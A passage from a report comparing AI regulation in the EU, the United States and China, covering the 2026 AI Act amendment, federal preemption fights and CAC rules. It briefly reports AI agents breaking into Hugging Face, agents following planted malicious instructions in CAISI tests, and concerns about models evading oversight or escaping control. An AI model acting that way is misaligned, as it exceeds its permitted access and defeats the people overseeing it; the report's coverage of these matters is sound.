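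Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are binding, so a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signatories can rely on the Code for this purpose once the Commission has assessed it as adequate, though it protects them less than a technical standard would. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a binding legal act. A company cannot be fined merely for breaking a commitment in the Code, but the breach could be used as evidence against it in a case about the underlying duty.

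### The AI Office and national authorities

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which police goods on sale, supervise most AI systems. The 2026 amendment transferred some of their work to the Office, which now has sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own model and of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. For example, the Office supervises a chatbot released by the model's developer, but a national authority normally supervises a start-up's chatbot built on the same model.

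National authorities still supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own model in several sensitive fields, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. They can also ask the AI Office to act against a company under its supervision, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act or explain why it won't. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to an AI system and impose fines, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

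Legislators decide which uses are acceptable, standards organisations supply the detail, and providers make most of the initial judgements, which two levels of government can overrule.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, came from a simplification package that the Commission proposed in 2025. Negotiators had expected to agree in late April 2026 but could not settle how to treat products that EU safety law already covers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin.

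The European Parliament and Council delayed those duties by 16 months, and the duties for AI in regulated products by 12. Their two main reasons were delays in technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how, and the legislators thought that keeping the original date did not justify the cost. The current timetable is as follows.

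| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans and the duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, and the marking duty for content generators already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
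| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amendment kept the main requirements for high-risk systems and the duties for general-purpose models. It also added two bans, one on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material and one on those that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Unlike the original bans, these depend partly on the provider's precautions. A general image generator that could foreseeably produce such material stays legal if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards against doing so.

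Some duties became lighter. Companies must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. AI in machinery will come under machinery law, and the Commission must add comparable protections to that law by August 2028. Small and medium-sized companies can use simpler paperwork.

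The amendment also lets more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Legislators accepted some intrusion on the right to privacy for the sake of equal treatment, and attached conditions on security and deletion.

### Whether the EU has given up on precaution

On its face, the delay is a retreat from precaution. Article 43 requires a stricter check for biometric systems when standards are missing, but in 2026 the lack of standards became a reason to let all high-risk systems onto the market without the Act's checks for at least another year.

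The delay also has a lasting effect, because high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. According to the amendment's recitals, selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that launches an applicant-ranking program in November 2027 could therefore sell it to private employers for years without doing a conformity assessment. The exemption was in the original Act, but the new dates extend it to products launched during the additional 16 months. Because companies update most software often, the size of the effect depends on what authorities count as a significant change.

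Supporters of the delay reply that legislators postponed the duties without lowering the standard of safety. A duty does little good if companies do not know how to meet it and no authority is ready to check compliance, and hurried self-assessments might have produced little more than paperwork. The new dates are fixed, so they do not move automatically if the technical standards are late again. In the meantime, EU law on data protection, employment, consumer rights and product safety still applies to the same systems.

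The reply is right about most of the amendment. But *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published by an independent website, goes too far in claiming that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, because the stricter literacy duty, though minor, had applied since February 2025. The exemption for older systems is more serious, and it is the best evidence that the delay will permanently reduce protection. A second postponement in 2027 would make the argument about timing much harder to believe.

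Even before the amendment, the Act was only partly precautionary. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* says, without giving a figure, that the large majority of AI systems belong to the bottom tier, minimal risk. The provider of a spam filter or a video game owes little under the Act beyond the literacy duty. The Act does not restrict a new use until legislators or the Commission add it to a list, whereas a fully precautionary law would restrict any new use until someone had shown it to be safe.

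The recitals to the ban on non-consensual intimate images cite the "widespread use" of systems that produce them, so legislators acted after the harm had spread. The Act is more precautionary about models with systemic risk, because their providers must look for dangers before anyone has been hurt. But even these providers do not need the AI Office's permission to release a model.

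## The United States: federal restraint, state laws and liability

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. Congress has passed a few narrow laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a victim's request. Otherwise the federal government relies on older laws, voluntary agreements, its power as a customer and the courts, while many states write their own rules. The federal and state governments answer the five questions differently.

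| Question | Federal government | States with AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms come first? | Threats to national security, and losing the technological lead to China | Catastrophes caused by frontier models, harm to children, unfair automated decisions, deepfakes |
| Who must show that a system is safe? | Developers may offer evidence; otherwise an agency or injured person must prove harm | The largest developers must publish safety plans in a few states; elsewhere, mostly the injured person |
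| Who decides? | The White House, existing agencies and courts | Legislatures, attorneys general and courts |
| What happens when the evidence is unclear? | The release goes ahead | The release usually goes ahead, sometimes with a duty to disclose the risks |
| What does the government trade? | Some protection at home, for speed | Some speed and uniformity, for earlier protection |

The states column simplifies a great deal. Nearly 40 states pursued AI legislation in 2025, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, but only California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier developers.

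### Older laws, lawsuits and contracts

A federal agency can act against an AI system only where an existing statute gives it the power. The Food and Drug Administration has strong powers over medical products, and it reviews many AI-based devices before anyone can sell them. In other fields, agencies mostly act after harm has occurred. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC acted under a general ban on unfair practices that dates from the 1930s.

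Existing laws apply to new AI products immediately, since fraud committed with AI is still fraud. But enforcement depends heavily on who runs the agency enforcing them. In 2024 the FTC stopped the company Rytr from offering a tool that could mass-produce fake customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, citing President Trump's AI policy, though the statute had not changed.

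Lawsuits fill some of the gaps. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and treated the app as a product that could be defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on that reading. OpenAI faces a class action and a suit by the state of California after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in the class action rely on a Californian law against computer fraud and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

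The threat of such cases can influence a developer before anyone is hurt. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. But the threat is weakest for the worst harms. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so any damage beyond that amount adds nothing to what it expects to lose in court.

The government can also set conditions as a customer. In July 2025 the White House, which counts political bias among the harms of AI, ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers that want federal contracts have to show how they comply, but they can still sell other models to everyone else.

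### From Biden's order to Trump's Action Plan

The main binding duty in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was fairly modest, although the order is often remembered as marking the strict period of federal policy. Companies had to report on their strongest models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but did not need permission to release them. This rule rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order also directed dozens of agencies to work on discrimination, privacy and the treatment of workers.

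In January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's executive order on AI, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review agency actions taken under the old order and suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American "dominance" in AI. It also called for a plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as the AI Action Plan. The plan lists more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. One is a review of past FTC orders that might burden AI companies, which led the FTC to set aside its order against Rytr.

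The plan still included safety measures. It recommended research into how models work internally, tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. But it dropped most of Biden's focus on discrimination and misinformation, and called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk.

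NIST, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards, cannot fine anyone. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing risks, but state legislators have given it some legal weight. In Texas, for example, a company that discovers that it has violated the state's AI law can defend itself partly by showing that it substantially followed NIST's guidance on generative AI.

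NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration created as the AI Safety Institute and the Commerce Department renamed in June 2025. Much of the testing continued under the new name. CAISI examines models under voluntary agreements with developers, concentrating on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also tests foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were about twelve times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. Such findings can embarrass a company or influence buyers, but CAISI cannot keep a model off the market.

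### Testing by agreement

The June 2026 order on early access is also voluntary, as is the accord that six companies signed in September. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by the same January date, which is a softer promise than the others.

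The December deadlines make the accord easier to check, because an outsider can at least ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms in September as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and the December deadlines change that only slightly.

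The administration's priorities are clearer from its choice of officials. The companies agreed the dates with a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the FTC, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump also asked the task force to consult consumers and religious organisations, but he probably would not have put his intelligence chief in charge if the administration saw AI mainly as a consumer product.

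### Preemption and the 99–1 vote

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can use it to set a floor, as with the minimum wage, where states may require more but not less. It can also set a ceiling, which stops states from adding requirements, and the argument over AI is about this second use.

House Republicans made the first serious attempt to stop states from regulating AI in 2025, when they put a ten-year moratorium on most such regulation into a large budget bill. The House passed the bill in May by one vote. In the Senate, sponsors tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so that a state could keep its rules if it gave up some funding. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors.

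Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the most important senator in the outcome. Her state had recently passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She first negotiated a shorter, five-year moratorium with exceptions, then abandoned it because it might still have weakened laws protecting children and artists. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

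The margin overstates the opposition. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it after the compromise failed, and others probably did the same. Still, the vote showed how weak the case was for blocking state laws without replacing them with federal protection. Many conservatives were unwilling to give up state laws on children, fraud and artists' rights for the sake of technology companies.

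Having failed in Congress, the White House tried to act alone. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also threatened some states' broadband funding. But a president cannot preempt state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law, and there is no general federal AI law. The usual constitutional argument is that the state law burdens interstate trade. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork production that mostly affected farmers in other states.

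The administration therefore still needs Congress. In its National Policy Framework of March 2026, it calls for a federal law that would leave states in control of consumer protection and their own purchasing, but bar them from regulating model development or holding developers liable when someone else misuses a model. According to the University of Turku's account, the framework also discourages creating a new federal AI regulator. If Congress adopted those limits and little else, few federal duties would replace the state duties that developers lost.

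### What the bills in Congress would require

Members of Congress have since proposed far more than that. The mildest proposals rely on disclosure and audits. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the main duties it would impose.

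The draft's safety framework would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish how they decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Developers would also have to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, respond to serious incidents and manage models used inside the company, including any that might evade oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. There would be outside audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

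In return, states could not regulate the development of models for three years, though they could still regulate their use. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its duties grow with the size of the developer and include risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and model cards, which are short documents on what a model can do and where it fails. The bill would also replace differing state rules with a uniform national standard.

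The Senate talks went further than the two House proposals, which, as their sponsors describe them, do not rely on a government veto over releases. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, worked with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill for the most capable models. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

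In a negligence suit, the injured person has to prove the case. The Senate draft would let an official ask the company for its evidence first, which would shift the burden of proof much more than another disclosure form would.

The Senate talks ran into trouble over who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) still considered the bill the most likely route to federal action that year. By the end of September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the election, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

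In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent systems and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill's definitions would make some of today's AI illegal. If so, its practical effect would depend much more on the list of precursors than on the word "superintelligence".

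None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, so Thune and Cruz will lose the posts from which they controlled the Senate's agenda. Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight.

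Trump remains an obstacle to any strict bill. Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The new majority can hold hearings and demand documents without Trump's signature, so oversight of the voluntary accord may change sooner than the law.

### The case for and against one national rule

A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for everyone. The University of Turku's account calls this the "New California Effect", a term from the scholar Wenlong Li. People in Ohio have some reason to object, since they did not elect California's legislators. A single federal rule would also spare small companies the cost of complying with fifty sets of state laws. And for risks such as biological weapons, federal agencies have classified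 information and specialists that no state can match.

Opponents of federal preemption usually reply that Congress moves too slowly to be the only legislature allowed to act. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the Obernolte-Trahan draft would turn the "current floor" on AI legislation into a federal ceiling. States have already acted on AI without waiting for Congress, and their mistakes can be corrected more easily. Colorado replaced its broad AI law within two years, whereas a bad national rule would bind everyone until Congress agreed to change it.

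The complaint about conflicting rules is less convincing for frontier models than for chatbots and automated decisions, where states have taken quite different approaches. New York revised its frontier-model law to follow California's more closely, and the $500 million and 50-person thresholds in the House draft match those in California's SB 53. A company that complies in one place has therefore done much of the work needed to comply in the others.

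Most of the disagreement is about what would replace the state laws. The 2025 moratorium offered no replacement, and the Senate rejected it almost unanimously. Trahan and Klobuchar, both Democrats, have been willing to discuss preemption in exchange for federal duties, which suggests that a stronger federal law could win support that a bare ban on state rules could not. The three-year limit in the House draft is a sensible protection, because the states would regain their powers if Congress let the federal rules become outdated. But three years is a long time in this field, and a state that discovered a new danger in model development during the first year would have to wait for the federal government to act.

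### Whether "light-touch" still fits

"Light-touch" is a fairly accurate description of current federal rules for releasing a model within the United States. A developer can decline early access, ignore the accord and release the model without breaking any general federal AI law. The developer still faces lawsuits and, in the three states with frontier laws, binding duties. Since all the leading American developers do business in California, few of them are subject only to federal rules.

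Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the terms several times. Officials can refuse a licence because of what a buyer might do with the chips. The White House rejects this kind of precautionary approval for the release of AI models. The two policies are consistent if the most important harm to prevent is a rival gaining ground, since strict rules on American developers could help that rival, while strict export rules could slow it down.

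Federal restraint may not last, even for domestic releases. A power to block models, which so far exists only in a stalled draft, would make the United States nearly as strict as the EU, and perhaps stricter, because European providers need no permission to release a model. Republican leaders helped negotiate that draft under a Republican president, so federal restraint looks more like this White House's policy than a settled American philosophy.

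## China: state supervision through targeted rules

Chinese regulators can already keep chatbots aimed at the public off the market, a power over AI models that American senators have only discussed. The main rules are a short set of interim measures on generative AI that seven government bodies issued in July 2023. AGORA's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), answers most of the five questions.

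Article 4 lists what providers must respect, starting with political order. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must not generate content that incites subversion, endangers national security or undermines social stability. The article then covers discrimination, intellectual property and fair competition, and finally health, reputation and privacy. The order alone is weak evidence of priority, but the content tests for chatbots also start with political order.

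A provider must show that its service is acceptable before the public can use it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, judges whether the provider has done so. Other ministries supervise AI in their own fields. Inspectors can ask a company to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

The measures are vaguer about how to handle unclear evidence. Article 3 provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision, a phrase *EADC* translates as "inclusive and prudent", and puts equal emphasis on development and security. The measures mainly sacrifice free expression, which is not among the personal rights that Article 4 protects.

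### One technology at a time

Chinese regulators usually write rules for one technology or problem at a time, which the University of Turku's account calls "small steps and targeted cuts". That account and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) list the main rules in order.

| In force | Subject | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see | Companies file their algorithms with the regulator |
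| January 2023 | Deep synthesis, meaning synthetic images, sound and video | Labels on content and checks on users' identity |
| August 2023 | Generative AI for the public | Duties on training data, illegal content and complaints |
| September 2025 | Labelling of AI-generated content | Both visible and hidden labels |
| July 2026 | Humanlike companions | Limits on emotional manipulation and on services for children |

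Later rules build on earlier ones. For example, the 2023 measures use the filing system from the rules on recommendation algorithms (Article 17) and the labeling requirements from the deep synthesis rules (Article 12).

The legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin defend this method in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They argue that risks differ widely between industries, so a targeted rule can be more precise than a general law, and that officials learn from each rule before Parliament writes a broader one. The method is also quick. The rules on AI companions took about seven months from public draft to entry into force, whereas the EU's AI Act took three years from first draft to adoption. *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* (张 and 蔡, 2026), a guide from the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, calls this "small, fast, flexible" lawmaking.

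Rules made by ministries rank below statutes, so the AI rules rest on older laws. The 2023 measures cite the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and mostly rely on them for penalties. If a chatbot company mishandles users' data, for instance, regulators can punish it under the privacy law. Where the statutes provide no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Zhi and Dai want to move some of the rules into higher-level legislation, which would make them easier to enforce.

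### What a chatbot provider does before launch

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to people in mainland China has five main tasks.

1. Check the training data. The company needs lawful sources, must respect intellectual property, and must have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. If people label the data by hand, it must give them clear rules and check samples of their work.
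2. Test the content. A national standard in force since November 2025 requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, according to the research group China Media Project (2025). The questions must cover every language and type of content the service offers, and the company must update them at least once a month.
3. Carry out a security assessment. Article 17 requires one for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".
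4. File with the CAC. The same article makes these services file their algorithms, and the CAC checks the model against its standards.
5. Prepare the labels. Users must be able to see or hear that AI made the content, and a hidden label makes the content traceable.

The tests cover 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values. Some of the others would be familiar to a European regulator. An earlier version of the standard, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed biased algorithms, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. It also had guidelines on answering questions about Chinese history and the political system.

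Filing works much like licensing. According to the China Media Project, no model can legally launch until it has met the CAC's standards. This is a stricter condition for launch than the EU sets for frontier models, but it has gaps. Local regulators have acted against services that never filed, according to the University of Turku's account. A translator's note in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* expresses doubt that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

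Supervision continues after launch. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities.

The 2023 measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A bank can build a model for its own staff without filing it under these measures, though the cybersecurity and data laws still apply. A company that offers its model through a programming interface counts as a provider, so it can't avoid the rules by letting others build the app.

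### What "anquan" means

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security, so a translator has to choose between them. In English, safety usually suggests protection from accidents and harmful products, while security suggests protection from attackers, spies or threats to the state.

The Chinese title of the standard behind the content tests uses the word *anquan* twice. It begins with *wangluo anquan jishu*, literally "network anquan technology", and then refers to basic *anquan* requirements for generative AI services. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* translates the first *anquan* as "Cybersecurity" and the second as "Safety".

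According to CSET's note, the draft "Basic Safety Requirements" deals with some cybersecurity problems but is mainly about preventing content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and bullying to criticism of its monopoly on power. The English title doesn't convey this, and neither would "Basic Security Requirements". Readers would probably expect "safety" to mean tests for dangerous medical advice or help with weapons, and "security" to mean defences against hackers.

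The problem also affects individual duties. Providers of AI companions must carry out an *anquan pinggu* (安全评估), the term used in 郭's (2026) official summary, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*. Latham & Watkins translate this as "safety assessment", whereas Mayer Brown (2026), describing the draft rules, use "security assessment". A researcher who relied on English summaries could record two duties instead of one. Coding each provision by the harm it describes avoids this mistake.

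### Four aims in one framework

The national standards committee on cybersecurity issued the AI Safety Governance Framework (official English text in SESEC, 2024), so its "safety" also translates *anquan*. The committee published the first version in September 2024 and a second a year later, and neither is binding. The second version covers nearly thirty risks, which Sheehan and Singer (2025) analysed in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

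Political control appears under the heading "information content risks". Concern for social stability shows in warnings that AI could sharply reduce demand for traditional labour, weaken people's ability to learn independently and make them emotionally dependent on machines.

The framework covers severe risks at greater length than its first version did. It warns that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and recommends keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. It also suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, to guard against loss of control.

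Industrial policy affects the choice of remedies. The framework pairs risks with technical countermeasures and grades AI systems by their intelligence, use and scale, so that regulators can treat minor uses lightly. Sheehan and Singer think Chinese policymakers hope that standards and testing will make burdensome new regulation unnecessary. The framework warns that criminals could use open models, which anyone can download and modify, to train malicious models. But the Chinese government generally supports open models, and the framework proposes little more than better assessment of flaws that spread from one model to another.

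These aims are more compatible than they may appear. In commentary reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Sheehan and Singer plausibly link these aims by arguing that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. A government that already wants to supervise chatbot output has its own reasons to worry about a system that does not follow instructions.

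The framework can also lead to firmer rules. Four months after the first version, the same committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second version, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

### The 2026 rules on companions and agents

In September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described a calmer period in which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) preferred to update the framework rather than issue binding rules. That period ended in April 2026, when the CAC and four other bodies published measures on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July.

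The measures cover AI that imitates a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction, such as a virtual friend. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and scientific research that involve no such interaction. Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other humanlike services. If a user appears dependent, the provider must show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact the person's guardian or emergency contact.

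The list of forbidden content again starts with national security and subversion, then covers self-harm and emotional manipulation. The same text therefore serves both political control and a concern for users that many European legislators would share.

Providers of any size must assess their service before launch and send a report to the provincial office of the CAC. They must do so again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The provincial office reviews reports in writing each year, and app stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing before they list it. Fines under the measures themselves cannot exceed 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), so an order to stop the service is a greater threat to a large company.

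China has so far issued policy guidance for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the opinions that the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued in May 2026. The three agencies ask developers to separate decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those an agent may make alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses to permit and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the opinions rely mainly on companies' self-assessment and platforms' own rules.

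Most of the document promotes the use of AI agents across the economy. Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". That description fits ordinary office software better than it fits sectors where regulators will decide in advance which uses to allow.

### Whether a general AI law has advanced

An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added the first provision on AI in a Chinese national statute. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI development while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* points out that the article does not create detailed duties for companies. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) treats the change as part of a turn toward sector-specific regulation.

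Other parts of the amendment may matter more to an AI company. They raise the fines for breaching cybersecurity duties and extend the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The higher fines can affect chatbot providers, even though Article 20 places no new duties on them, because the measures on generative AI rely on this law for some of their penalties.

The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work toward a general AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but, according to Legal 500, has published no official draft. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the State Council added faster work on a comprehensive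 law to its agenda.

The latest promise came on 3 November 2026, when Wang Ruomeng, an official at the economic planning agency, said that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) adds that China still had no national law devoted to AI. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that three days later the legislature's standing committee adopted several laws, none of them on AI, but ratified an agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization.

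Official support for a general law has grown, but without a draft its requirements are unknown. The planning agency's role suggests that the law will promote the industry as well as restrain it. At a press conference in July, the agency's spokesman promised faster legislation, praised the industry's growth of more than 30% and called for action on AI's effects on jobs, as 信報財經新聞's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports. Wang's list implies that targeted rules will continue alongside any general law.

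### Information control or catastrophic risk

Observers disagree about how seriously Chinese policymakers take the most severe risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that AI safety in China primarily means political control. A body involved in drafting the content standard also helped write a set of sample questions that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Seventeen companies signed a voluntary AI safety pledge in December 2024, which some Western researchers took as a sign of shared concern about catastrophe. Ten of those companies also contributed to the content standard.

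Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but added similar praise. A single question is a very small test, but the answers match the written rules.

The history of the content standard supports the same conclusion. An early draft of the technical document it was based on mentioned deception by AI and the production of biological weapons as long-term risks, but the first draft of the more authoritative national standard left them out.

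Most evidence of real concern comes from documents without legal force. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, an official summary of a leadership meeting referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for early warning and emergency response systems. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched what they describe as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The second framework followed that September.

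Diplomacy does not explain the framework very well. The CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations meetings a week later, and the framework's first version had already led to Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer conclude that its main audience is domestic.

The two views overlap. Sheehan and Singer agree with Colville that control of political content has driven China's binding rules, and they expect it to stay prominent. They also find that the government gives more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, and that Chinese testing for frontier dangers lags behind American testing. Colville supports dialogue on catastrophic risks. The evidence supports both Colville's description of the binding rules up to 2025 and Sheehan and Singer's claim that concern about severe risk is growing among the experts who advise the government.

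The May 2026 opinions on agents mention loss of control but do not make it central. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think people can always restrain an agent by limiting its computing power, money and permissions, or by shutting it down.

The exemption for research and internal use is the strongest sign that the 2023 measures were designed to keep forbidden content from the public. An unreleased model can't spread such content, but it could still escape control or help someone design a weapon, and the exemption leaves those dangers unaddressed. Ethics rules issued in spring 2026 may narrow this gap, because they require expert review of some high-risk AI activities, including systems that make autonomous decisions where safety is critical. A binding duty to test unreleased frontier models for catastrophic dangers would narrow it much further.

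## The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India

While the United States and China can regulate most frontier developers at home, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India mostly have to regulate the use of models built elsewhere. These five countries answer the five questions quite differently, but all rely heavily on guidance.

### Governing models from abroad

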